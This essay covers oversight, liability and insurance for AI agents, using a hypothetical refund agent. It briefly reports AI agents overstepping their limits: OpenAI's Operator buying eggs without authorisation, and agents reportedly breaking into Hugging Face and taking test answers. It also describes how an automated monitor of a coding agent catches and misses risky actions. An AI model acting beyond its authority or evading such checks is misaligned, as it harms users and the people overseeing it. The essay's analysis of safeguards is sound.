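A reviewer who has to approve every refund spreads their attention over 990 correct ones to find ten wrong ones. One who did as badly as Anthropic's testers would catch one or two of the ten.

The shop could instead take a random sample of 100 refunds a day and examine them properly. The sample would contain only about one error, so checking it would prevent few losses, but it would give the shop an unbiased estimate of the agent's error rate. After a month, the reviewer would have found about 30 errors in 3,000 refunds and would soon notice if the rate doubled. Random sampling is almost useless against severe errors, because if one occurs every 1,000 days, a 10% sample would include one about every 27 years.

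A system that escalates by stakes sends the reviewer only the cases that could do the most harm. Ordinary software can easily do part of this, for example by holding every refund above a certain amount. Anthropic's system similarly lets its coding agent read files without a check and edit files inside the user's project, where the user can undo the changes. Commands with wider effects go to the automated check.

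That kind of check could also choose which cases the shop's reviewer sees. If it performed on refunds as Anthropic's does on code, missing 17% of errors and wrongly flagging 0.4% of correct decisions, it would flag about eight wrong refunds and four correct ones a day.

| Arrangement | Refunds the reviewer sees each day | Wrong refunds among them | Time for each refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1,000 | 10 | 29 seconds |
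| Random sample | 100 | About 1 | About 5 minutes |
| Refunds that the check flags | About 12 | About 8 | About 40 minutes |

The reviewer would have plenty of time and would not fall into a habit of approving refunds, because most of the flagged ones would be wrong. However, the figures are optimistic, because a dangerous command can be recognized from the command itself, while a refund for a coat that the customer damaged at home looks the same as any other. A reviewer who saw only flagged refunds would also miss the bad ones that the check cleared. The reviewer has enough spare time to examine a random sample of cleared refunds too, which would show the shop whether the check was getting worse.

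### Stopping the system and falling back to a safe state

When two checks disagree, the shop can stop before working out which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that did this. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their results differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures to fly and land safely. On the railway around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red if two programs gave different answers. In both cases, an error in one program leads to a delay or extra work instead of an accident, but the comparison doesn't detect an error that both programs share.

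A system like this needs a safe state to fall back to. A stopped train is usually safe, and so is a refund the shop hasn't paid yet. A nuclear reactor is harder to make safe, because its core still needs cooling after it shuts down. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down automatically soon after the first fault, as designed, but the core went without enough cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of it melted.

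An agent may also be halfway through a job when somebody stops it. If the refund agent is exchanging a coat, it may have cancelled the old order without creating the new one, which leaves the customer with neither a coat nor a refund. The system should finish the job or reverse it before stopping. If it can't, it should at least leave a list of unfinished jobs for an employee.

Anthropic's coding agent stops if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and a person then decides what happens next. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends. When the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, three wrong blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely unless they had a common cause, so a run of three is a good sign that something is wrong. The limit of 20 is less suited to an agent that runs all the time, because the agent would accumulate 20 wrong blocks after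 about 5,000 harmless actions. The refund agent would reach that number in five days if it took one action per refund. The shop would do better to count blocks per day.

Anyone on duty should be able to stop the refund agent, much as any sailor can abort a carrier landing, because holding refunds for an hour rarely hurts anyone. Restarting the agent carries more risk, so the shop might allow it only after somebody knows what went wrong. Meanwhile, employees have to process the refunds. If one reviewer can handle 100 a day, 2,700 customers will be waiting after three days. The shop needs to arrange extra staff before it deploys the agent, or a manager facing that queue will be tempted to restart it with the fault still there.

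## Who pays when the system causes harm

Some errors will get past every limit and check, and somebody has to bear the loss. When the refund agent pays $50 to a customer who wasn't entitled to it, the shop loses the money. The shop can ask for it back, but pursuing the customer would probably cost more than $50, so the shop has to absorb the loss or get the developer to pay.

The $1,000,000 loss could fall on other people. Suppose the shop also runs a marketplace for small traders and keeps their takings in its payments account. If the agent sends $1,000,000 of that money to a stranger, the shop still owes it to the traders under its contracts. If the shop can't pay, the traders will look for somebody else to sue.

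### Four forms of liability

**Fault-based liability**, or negligence, requires the victim to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A shop that gave its agent unrestricted access to the traders' money was probably careless. The developer may have been careless too, for example if it knew that the model sometimes sent huge payments and didn't warn anyone. To recover $50 from the developer, the shop would have to show that carelessness caused that particular error, but a 1% error rate doesn't prove that.

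**Strict liability** applies no matter how careful the liable party was. A developer strictly liable for its model's errors would owe the shop $50 for each wrong refund, or about $500 a day, and would probably raise its price to match. It would also owe the $1,000,000.

**Vicarious liability** makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits while doing the job. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) considers how this could apply to AI agents in the United States. If courts treated the refund agent like an employee, the shop could owe the traders $1,000,000 even if it had chosen and supervised the agent well. The shop would bear the $50 loss itself, since it can't be liable to itself. But the employee must have done something wrong, and software has no legal duties to break. A court might have to ask whether a person who made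 the same payment would have been careless.

**Product liability** makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. US law recognises defects in design, manufacturing and warnings. Liability is usually strict, but Gabison and Xian note that courts often judge a design by comparing it with the alternatives, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careful. The shop or the traders could argue that the model had a defective design. But US courts have usually classified software as a service, not a product, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

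The refund agent's victims face a further problem because they have lost only money. Negligence and product liability developed to deal with injuries and damaged property, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who has no contract with the defendant. For most of the refund agent's errors, the contracts will therefore matter more than any of the four forms of liability.

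### How much care is enough

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for negligence. A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

The original refund agent has about a one in 1,000 chance each day of causing a $1,000,000 loss, so the expected loss is $1,000 a day. Suppose the $500 cap costs $120 a day, mostly for an employee to handle larger refunds. Leaving out the cap would be careless, but letting some refunds through without human review would not be. Reviewing every refund would take more than ten people. At $200 a day each, they would cost over $2,000 a day and prevent at most $1,500 of expected losses.

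The formula gets harder to apply when several parties could have prevented the harm. Suppose the developer could also supply a model that makes a tenth as many errors, at an extra cost of $600 a day.

| Precautions | Cost per day | Remaining expected loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Cap | $120 | $500 | $620 |
| Better model | $600 | $150 | $750 |
| Both | $720 | $50 | $770 |

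Without a cap, the better model saves $1,350 a day, well above its $600 cost. With a cap, it saves only $450 and isn't worth buying. Likewise, the cap saves only $100 a day if the shop already has the better model. A court therefore can't judge one party's precautions without knowing what the other did. If neither took any, each can claim it expected the other to act.

The court also needs to know *P*, and measuring the rate of severe errors would take years of records. If the true chance of a severe loss were one in 10,000 a day, the cap would save an average of $100 a day, and the shop could reasonably leave it out. Two experts whose estimates of *P* differ by a factor of ten could give a court opposite answers, and after a $1,000,000 loss the higher estimate will probably sound more convincing.

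### The cheapest avoider

Another approach is to put liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it, and the court doesn't need to work out the best level of care. Gabison and Xian, drawing on a 1972 article by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, use this idea to support liability for AI providers. Users may be unable to tell whether an agent is defective, or to fix a defective one.

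That seems right for errors in the model's reasoning but not for the size of the loss. In the table, the shop can prevent the $1,000,000 loss for $120 a day, while the developer would have to spend $600 just to make it less likely. A sensible rule might make the developer pay for ordinary errors and the shop pay for severe losses, at least where the shop decides what the agent can access.

Users control some safeguards too. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs in 2025. Fowler had logged the agent into a grocery account that held his payment details, but had not authorised it to buy anything. OpenAI's safeguard, which was supposed to make the agent ask before any irreversible action, failed. Fowler could have prevented the purchase at no cost by removing his card from the account. But he had good reason to rely on the safeguard,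 and OpenAI could repair it for every user at once, so OpenAI seems to be the party that could prevent such harm at lower cost.

Putting the whole loss on one party can make the others careless. If OpenAI always paid, users would have less reason to protect their cards. To counter this, courts often divide the loss among the parties at fault or reduce the award to a careless victim, but they then have to judge everyone's precautions again.

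Contracts can also divide the loss. Gabison and Xian cite the economist Ronald Coase for the idea that parties can bargain over who bears a risk once the law is clear about who would otherwise bear it. A large retailer might get a developer to accept some of the risk in return for a higher price. A small shop usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. A stranger whom the agent harms has no contract to negotiate.

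### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on the day their grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of CA$1,630.36 and applied within the week. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay the difference.

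Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

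Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a form of fault-based liability that can cover purely financial losses. It has five parts:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling them a service.
- The chatbot's statement was wrong.
- Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Nothing told them that one part of the website was more trustworthy than another, and customers shouldn't have to check one page against the next.
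- Moffatt lost money as a result, since they would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

The airline also relied on its contract terms but didn't provide a copy of them, so that defence failed. The tribunal calculated that the flights should have cost $979.48 and awarded the difference, $650.88. With interest and fees, the total came to $812.02.

The finding that Air Canada was careless is the weakest part of the decision as a guide to later cases. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal inferred carelessness mostly from the wrong answer itself. If other courts did the same, deployers would in practice be strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's developer was liable. The legal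 scholar Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list for lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

### Later cases

California has since passed a law that bars one version of Air Canada's argument. As of January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in the state's courts by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

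Some of the main US rulings concern whether a case can go ahead, not who finally pays. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim against Workday, which makes software that screens job applicants, because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to the company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after a teenager's death. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its chatbots expressed. Both rulings let claimants pursue claims against the company that built the system, which Moffatt didn't try to do.

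The Hugging Face incident may lead to more direct answers. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI is facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. It covers software that customers use over the internet as well as software they install, according to a recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

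Suppose a family uses a household agent, and it deletes 20 years of photographs. They could make a claim under the directive as follows:

1. They present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's records.
2. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
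3. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the loss if the loss is typical of such a defect.
4. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the loss, is likely.
5. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

The family could claim from the company that sold the agent under its own name. If the fault lay in a model that another company had supplied as a component, they could claim the whole sum from either company, and no contract term could take away that right. The seller would also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, as long as it still controlled the software.

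Developers keep some protection. A model isn't defective merely because its developer or a competitor has released a safer one. In most countries, a developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for language models, whose failures often surprise their developers.

The directive would not help the shop or its traders. It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used only for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses from giving their login details to an AI agent.

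EU countries have to put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that day. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). That makes at least four of the 27 countries, and others may have followed since the survey. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't sue a company under the directive, because directives bind governments, not private companies.

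### The withdrawn directive and the US bills

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It dealt with fault-based claims, which the Product Liability Directive leaves to each country. A 2024 text from the Council of the EU describes its purpose as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but once they had shown that a company broke a duty of care, the court could often have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. This could have helped people with purely financial losses or claims against deployers, where national law allowed such claims.

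Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to bring back AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies behave and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation.

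In the United States, state law mostly governs liability, and some proposals in Congress would expand it while others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish details of how the systems work. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are pushing for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress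 hasn't passed by early January 2027.

### Why liability may not prevent harm

Liability encourages care only if the party that could prevent the harm expects to pay for it. The $120 cap prevents $1,000 a day of expected severe losses, so a shop that expects to pay for those losses in full will install the cap. Several things can change that calculation.

Victims may be unable to prove who caused the harm. If they succeed in only one case in ten, the shop's expected liability falls to $100 a day, and the cap no longer pays for itself. Even identifying the agent can be difficult. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A small business would have been much less likely to trace the attack. *The OpenAI hacking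 case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) also raises the problem of agents that have no owner to sue.

A defendant may also be too poor to pay. If the shop is a limited company with assets of $100,000, it can lose no more than that. Its expected liability is again $100 a day, so it saves $20 a day by leaving out the cap and risking bankruptcy. If it did go bankrupt, the traders would recover at most a tenth of their money. Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy.

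The developer may have avoided the loss by contract. If its terms make the shop responsible for everything the agent does, the developer gains nothing directly from preventing ordinary errors, even when it could prevent them more cheaply than anyone else. Competition may still push the developer to reduce them, because shops will pay more for a model that makes fewer wrong refunds. Competition does less to reduce severe errors, which shops can't easily measure.

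Some harms are too large for legal damages to cover. If an agent helped cause a $1 trillion disaster, the developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. It would lose no more money than in a disaster just large enough to bankrupt it. No payment can compensate people who have died, and in a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to order one.

### Damages for near misses and other remedies

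Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts collect them earlier, in cases where a system did limited harm but could easily have done far more. The developer would compensate the victim and also pay punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Their amount would reflect the part of the risk that the developer could never pay for if a catastrophe occurred.

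Suppose a type of failure causes $1 million of harm in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the remaining case. A developer worth $1 billion would leave $9 billion of the larger harm unpaid. If that shortfall were charged across the 999 smaller cases, it would add about $9 million to each, so the developer would pay about $10 million every time the failure did $1 million of harm. The developer would then have a reason to fix the failure before the $10 billion case occurred.

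The Hugging Face break-in looks like a case of this kind. The agent reportedly took answers to a test, which Porcaro describes as fairly harmless data, but it might have broken into a more sensitive system. Ordinary damages would cover only what Hugging Face lost.

The main difficulty is that a court would have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that hasn't happened. If the $10 billion case were ten times less likely, the punitive damages would fall from $9 million to about $900,000, and no test could show which figure was right. A rough estimate might still be better than treating the risk as zero, as a court does when it awards only the actual loss.

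The proposal would also require changes to American law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, a condition that Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages will seldom be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. The example's ratio of nine to one is just below that level, but a possible loss of $100 billion would require a ratio of about 99 to one. Nobody has a reason to sue over a near miss that causes no harm. The proposal would also give developers more reason to hide near misses or settle them quietly, so it would work best with a legal duty to report them.

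A simpler remedy is to make developers strictly liable for serious harm from advanced AI. Porcaro argues that American courts could treat it as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with explosives, because some risk remains however careful the developer is. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, only what caused the harm, but the developer could still go bankrupt. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that strict liability could discourage open-source development, since a developer that gives its model away can't control how people use it. It might also push AI companies to compete with their own customers, perhaps because a company that is liable for every use of its model would rather provide those services itself.

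Haykel discusses two alternatives that rely less on lawsuits. One gives companies immunity if they accept outside audits and publish information about their systems. This could encourage them to be open about failures, but victims would go uncompensated unless the law provided for them separately. The auditors would also have to find problems that a lawsuit might otherwise have exposed. The other alternative is a fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault. It could compensate the shop's traders quickly, even if the shop was bankrupt. But if every company paid the same contribution, a shop that left out the $120 cap would pay no more than one that installed it.

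## Insurance as a source of money and of safety rules

An insurer can charge a shop more for leaving out the $500 refund cap, which a fund with equal contributions can't do. The insurer can also pay the traders when the shop is bankrupt. Supporters of AI insurance hope it will make agents safer too, because insurers have a good reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for.

### What it would cost to insure the refund agent

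The original refund agent causes a $1,000,000 loss once every 1,000 days on average, or 0.365 times a year, so the expected loss is $365,000 a year. If 30% of the premium goes on the insurer's staff, commissions and profit, the other 70% has to cover the losses. The premium is then

$365,000 / 0.7 ≈ $521,000 a year.

A model that makes a tenth as many errors, including severe ones, would cut the premium to about $52,000. The $500 cap would remove nearly all of the premium, leaving only a charge for the chance that the cap fails or that the agent makes thousands of small payments. The cap costs the shop $43,800 a year, and the better model costs $219,000. The savings on the premium would cover the cost of either one.

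Insuring the ten ordinary errors a day makes less sense. They cost a fairly predictable $182,500 a year, and the insurer would have to charge about $78,000 more than it paid back. Policies usually have a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, so small losses stay with the customer.

To set the right price, the insurer has to find out whether the shop has a cap. It could send an engineer to test the cap, make the cap a condition of the policy, and later check that it is still there. A single shop can't learn much from one loss every three years, but the insurer would gradually learn from many shops' claims which safeguards prevent losses.

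Insurers have done similar work on other technologies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) gives two American examples. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity, and the Closed Claims Project turned old malpractice claims into medical guidance that helped reduce deaths sharply. Car insurers also fund an institute that crash-tests cars. Engineers and governments were working on the same problems, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from insurers. The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, and other authors work for insurers, brokers and AI developers.

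### Exclusions and silent cover

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from an insurance policy. Many American insurers base their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

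- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work.

According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model would almost certainly qualify.

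More than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, mostly with ISO's wording, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. An insurer with permission to use an exclusion may not use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. But Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, and no replacement cover from insurers selling state-approved policies.

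Some insurers want to exclude more than ISO does. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a company could lose its cover because somebody mentioned AI in a lawsuit, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

The ISO exclusions would make little difference in the refund agent's case, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, and the shop and its traders would lose only money. The shop would have to claim on its cyber policy, its policy for professional mistakes, or a separate crime policy, which CSIS says most companies don't have. The exclusions matter more to a company whose agent controls machinery or gives medical advice.

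Many other policies don't mention AI. Insurance lawyers call this "silent" cover, and Trout and colleagues think it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the customer can't be sure of being paid. For example, a cyber policy may cover the actions of a "user". If that means an employee or a contractor, the insurer might refuse to pay for something an agent did. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, dealt with the same problem in 2019 by telling its members to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. Trout and colleagues want insurers to do this for AI.

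Observers disagree about how serious the insurers' retreat is. CSIS warns that companies may give up uses of AI that they can't insure. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey reply that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has criticised broad exclusions and pointed to "very limited claim activity to date". Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Doyle has an interest in insurers offering it. There may also be few claims simply because companies only recently began to use agents.

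### What the new policies cover

Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for US businesses that use AI agents. The insurer Cowbell announced it in November 2026, and it goes on sale on January 1, 2027. The policy covers an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, or producing inaccurate output. It can pay for investigating the incident, correcting the output, and replacing money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls. It can also pay legal costs and damages if somebody sues.

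If the refund agent sent $1,000,000 to a stranger, the payment would clearly exceed a mandate that limited refunds to $500. If the shop had set no limit, Cowbell might argue that nobody had manipulated the agent, no approval was missing and no control had failed. The shop's claim could depend on whether it had written a proper mandate. Cowbell's announcement did not include a maximum payout or a list of the safeguards customers need.

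Other specialist insurers have published their limits. The figures below come from CSIS, Armilla AI and Atrium, an insurer that backs Testudo.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Maximum per customer |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Harm from AI agents, such as wrong information given to a customer | $50 million |
| Armilla AI | Inaccurate output, poor performance, breaches of regulations | $25 million |
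| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | $9.25 million |

These sellers assess customers in different ways. AIUC requires a certificate, while each Armilla policy comes with an independent certification of the AI system and a risk report. The insurer Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the model misses it. This target works for frequent errors, which are easy to count, but an error that happens once in a million requests would barely change the model's accuracy.

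Some policies don't cover companies like the shop. An addition to AXA XL's cyber policy covers businesses that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use another company's service.

The limits in the table would be ample for the shop but not for a leading developer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Developers also limit what they owe their customers. Under OpenAI's standard business terms, its liability can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the shop paid $20,000 a year for a model on these terms, it could recover at most $20,000 of a $1 million loss from the developer.

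### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC sells insurance to companies whose AI agents meet AIUC-1, a standard it developed. Rune Kvist of AIUC told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test Toyota's cars, and that AI needs similar independent testing.

One certified company is ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents. Its employee Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, explains that the standard has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The last area concerns misuse, such as cyberattacks. The requirements break down into 130 controls, of which 65 are mandatory and 65 depend on what the agent does. A company gets certified as follows:

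1. Assessors review what its agents do and identify missing safeguards.
2. The company fixes the gaps.
3. AIUC runs simulated attacks on the live system, looking for false answers, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and other failures.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. BSI, the British standards body, audits companies' policies and operating procedures for the scheme.

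Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts a year, and the technical tests take place every quarter. ElevenLabs presents the certificate as the basis for insurance against mistakes such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

Quarterly testing suits AI agents better than an annual questionnaire because a new model may behave differently. But the tests can't reveal much about severe errors. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories. Even if an agent passed that many without a failure, the rule of three would show only that it probably fails in fewer than about one in 2,000 cases of the kind tested. That isn't enough to rule out the one-in-a-million errors that matter most to the shop. Simulated attacks are harder than ordinary requests, so they may find weaknesses sooner, but they don't measure how often severe errors will happen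 in the shop.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and sells the insurance, so it gains customers when more companies pass. If it has to pay claims itself, it also has a reason to fail unsafe agents. One of ElevenLabs' customers, the Italian property website Immobiliare.it, got its agent certified in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. This may have been quick because ElevenLabs had already met many of the requirements for its customers, or because the standard isn't very demanding. The best way to judge the standard would be to compare losses from certified and uncertified agents, but the insurance is too new for that.

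### Few past claims and changing models

The refund agent's premium of $521,000 is right only if the insurer has correctly estimated how often severe errors happen. If they were ten times more frequent than estimated, the right premium would be about $5.2 million, and an insurer that charged $521,000 would lose heavily.

Insurers normally estimate loss rates from past claims, but they have few claims involving AI, and the amounts vary enormously. CSIS compares the roughly CA$812 that Air Canada owed over its chatbot with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. Respondents to a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market relied mostly on opinion because insurers collected little data on that use.

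More claims will help insurers set prices, but they may go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, claims from a year ago would come from agents that could only complete tasks about an eighth as long. Trout and colleagues suggest using test scores to set prices while claims are scarce.

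Test scores would be more useful for pricing ordinary errors than severe ones, because 5,835 tests are too few to reveal a one-in-a-million failure. A cap is much easier to check, so an insurer can price severe losses more confidently from the shop's architecture than from its model's reliability.

### When one model fails for many customers

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, so that the many who don't have an accident in a given year pay for the few who do. Suppose an insurer covers 100 shops with the original refund agent. If their severe losses are independent, the insurer can expect 36 or 37 of them a year, and between 25 and 48 in about 95% of years. It has $36.5 million from premiums to pay claims, so an additional reserve of about $12 million would cover the excess in most bad years.

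If every severe loss instead came from a defect in a model that all 100 shops use, they would all lose $1,000,000 on the same day. The insurer's average loss would still be $36.5 million a year, but it would pay nothing in about seven years out of ten and at least $100 million in the others. Adding customers would make this worse. With 10,000 shops, independent losses would be very predictable, but a shared failure would cost $10 billion.

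Real losses probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. When many companies depend on one supplier, a single failure can affect many of them at once. In 2024, a faulty update to ordinary security software from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage.

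*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the failure of a widely used model. Trout and colleagues want a large market for AI insurance, but even they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. A shop's AI insurance could therefore leave it uncovered when its model fails, at least if the failure affects everyone who uses the model.

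Limits outside the model reduce this problem. If each of the 100 shops enforces a daily cap of $75,000, a shared defect can cost them together at most $7.5 million in a day instead of $100 million. The shops could still all exceed the cap at once if they used the same faulty gateway to enforce it.

### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make customers careless, a problem called moral hazard. If the shop pays the same premium with or without the $500 cap, it can save $43,800 a year by removing the cap and leave the insurer with the losses.

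A deductible returns some of the risk to the shop. With a deductible of $120,000, removing the cap would cost the shop an average of 0.365 × $120,000 = $43,800 a year, the same amount it would save. A higher deductible would make the cap worth keeping. But a shop with assets of $100,000 couldn't pay a deductible that large, so the insurer would have to check that the cap exists.

The insurer could make the cap a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the shop removed it. This would give the shop a strong reason to keep the cap, but the traders might get nothing if the shop removed it anyway. The law can prevent this by making the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from its customer, as British motor insurers may have to.

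A related problem, adverse selection, arises before anyone buys a policy. If half the shops have caps and the insurer can't tell which, it might charge every shop an average premium of about $261,000. Shops with caps have almost no severe losses to insure, so they would turn it down. The insurer would then have to charge the rest $521,000, which they might not be able to afford.

### What cyber insurance did for security

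Cyber insurance offers the closest evidence on whether insurers can solve these problems. In 2012, the US government brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market, hoping insurers would identify the best security measures and reward companies for adopting them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that the market grew but did little to improve security.

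Cyber insurers assessed companies mainly through long questionnaires, and most set prices by revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security therefore often paid the same premium as one that spent less. Insurers could learn from a questionnaire that a company encrypted its data, but not whether it had done so properly. They also had incomplete records of past attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply.

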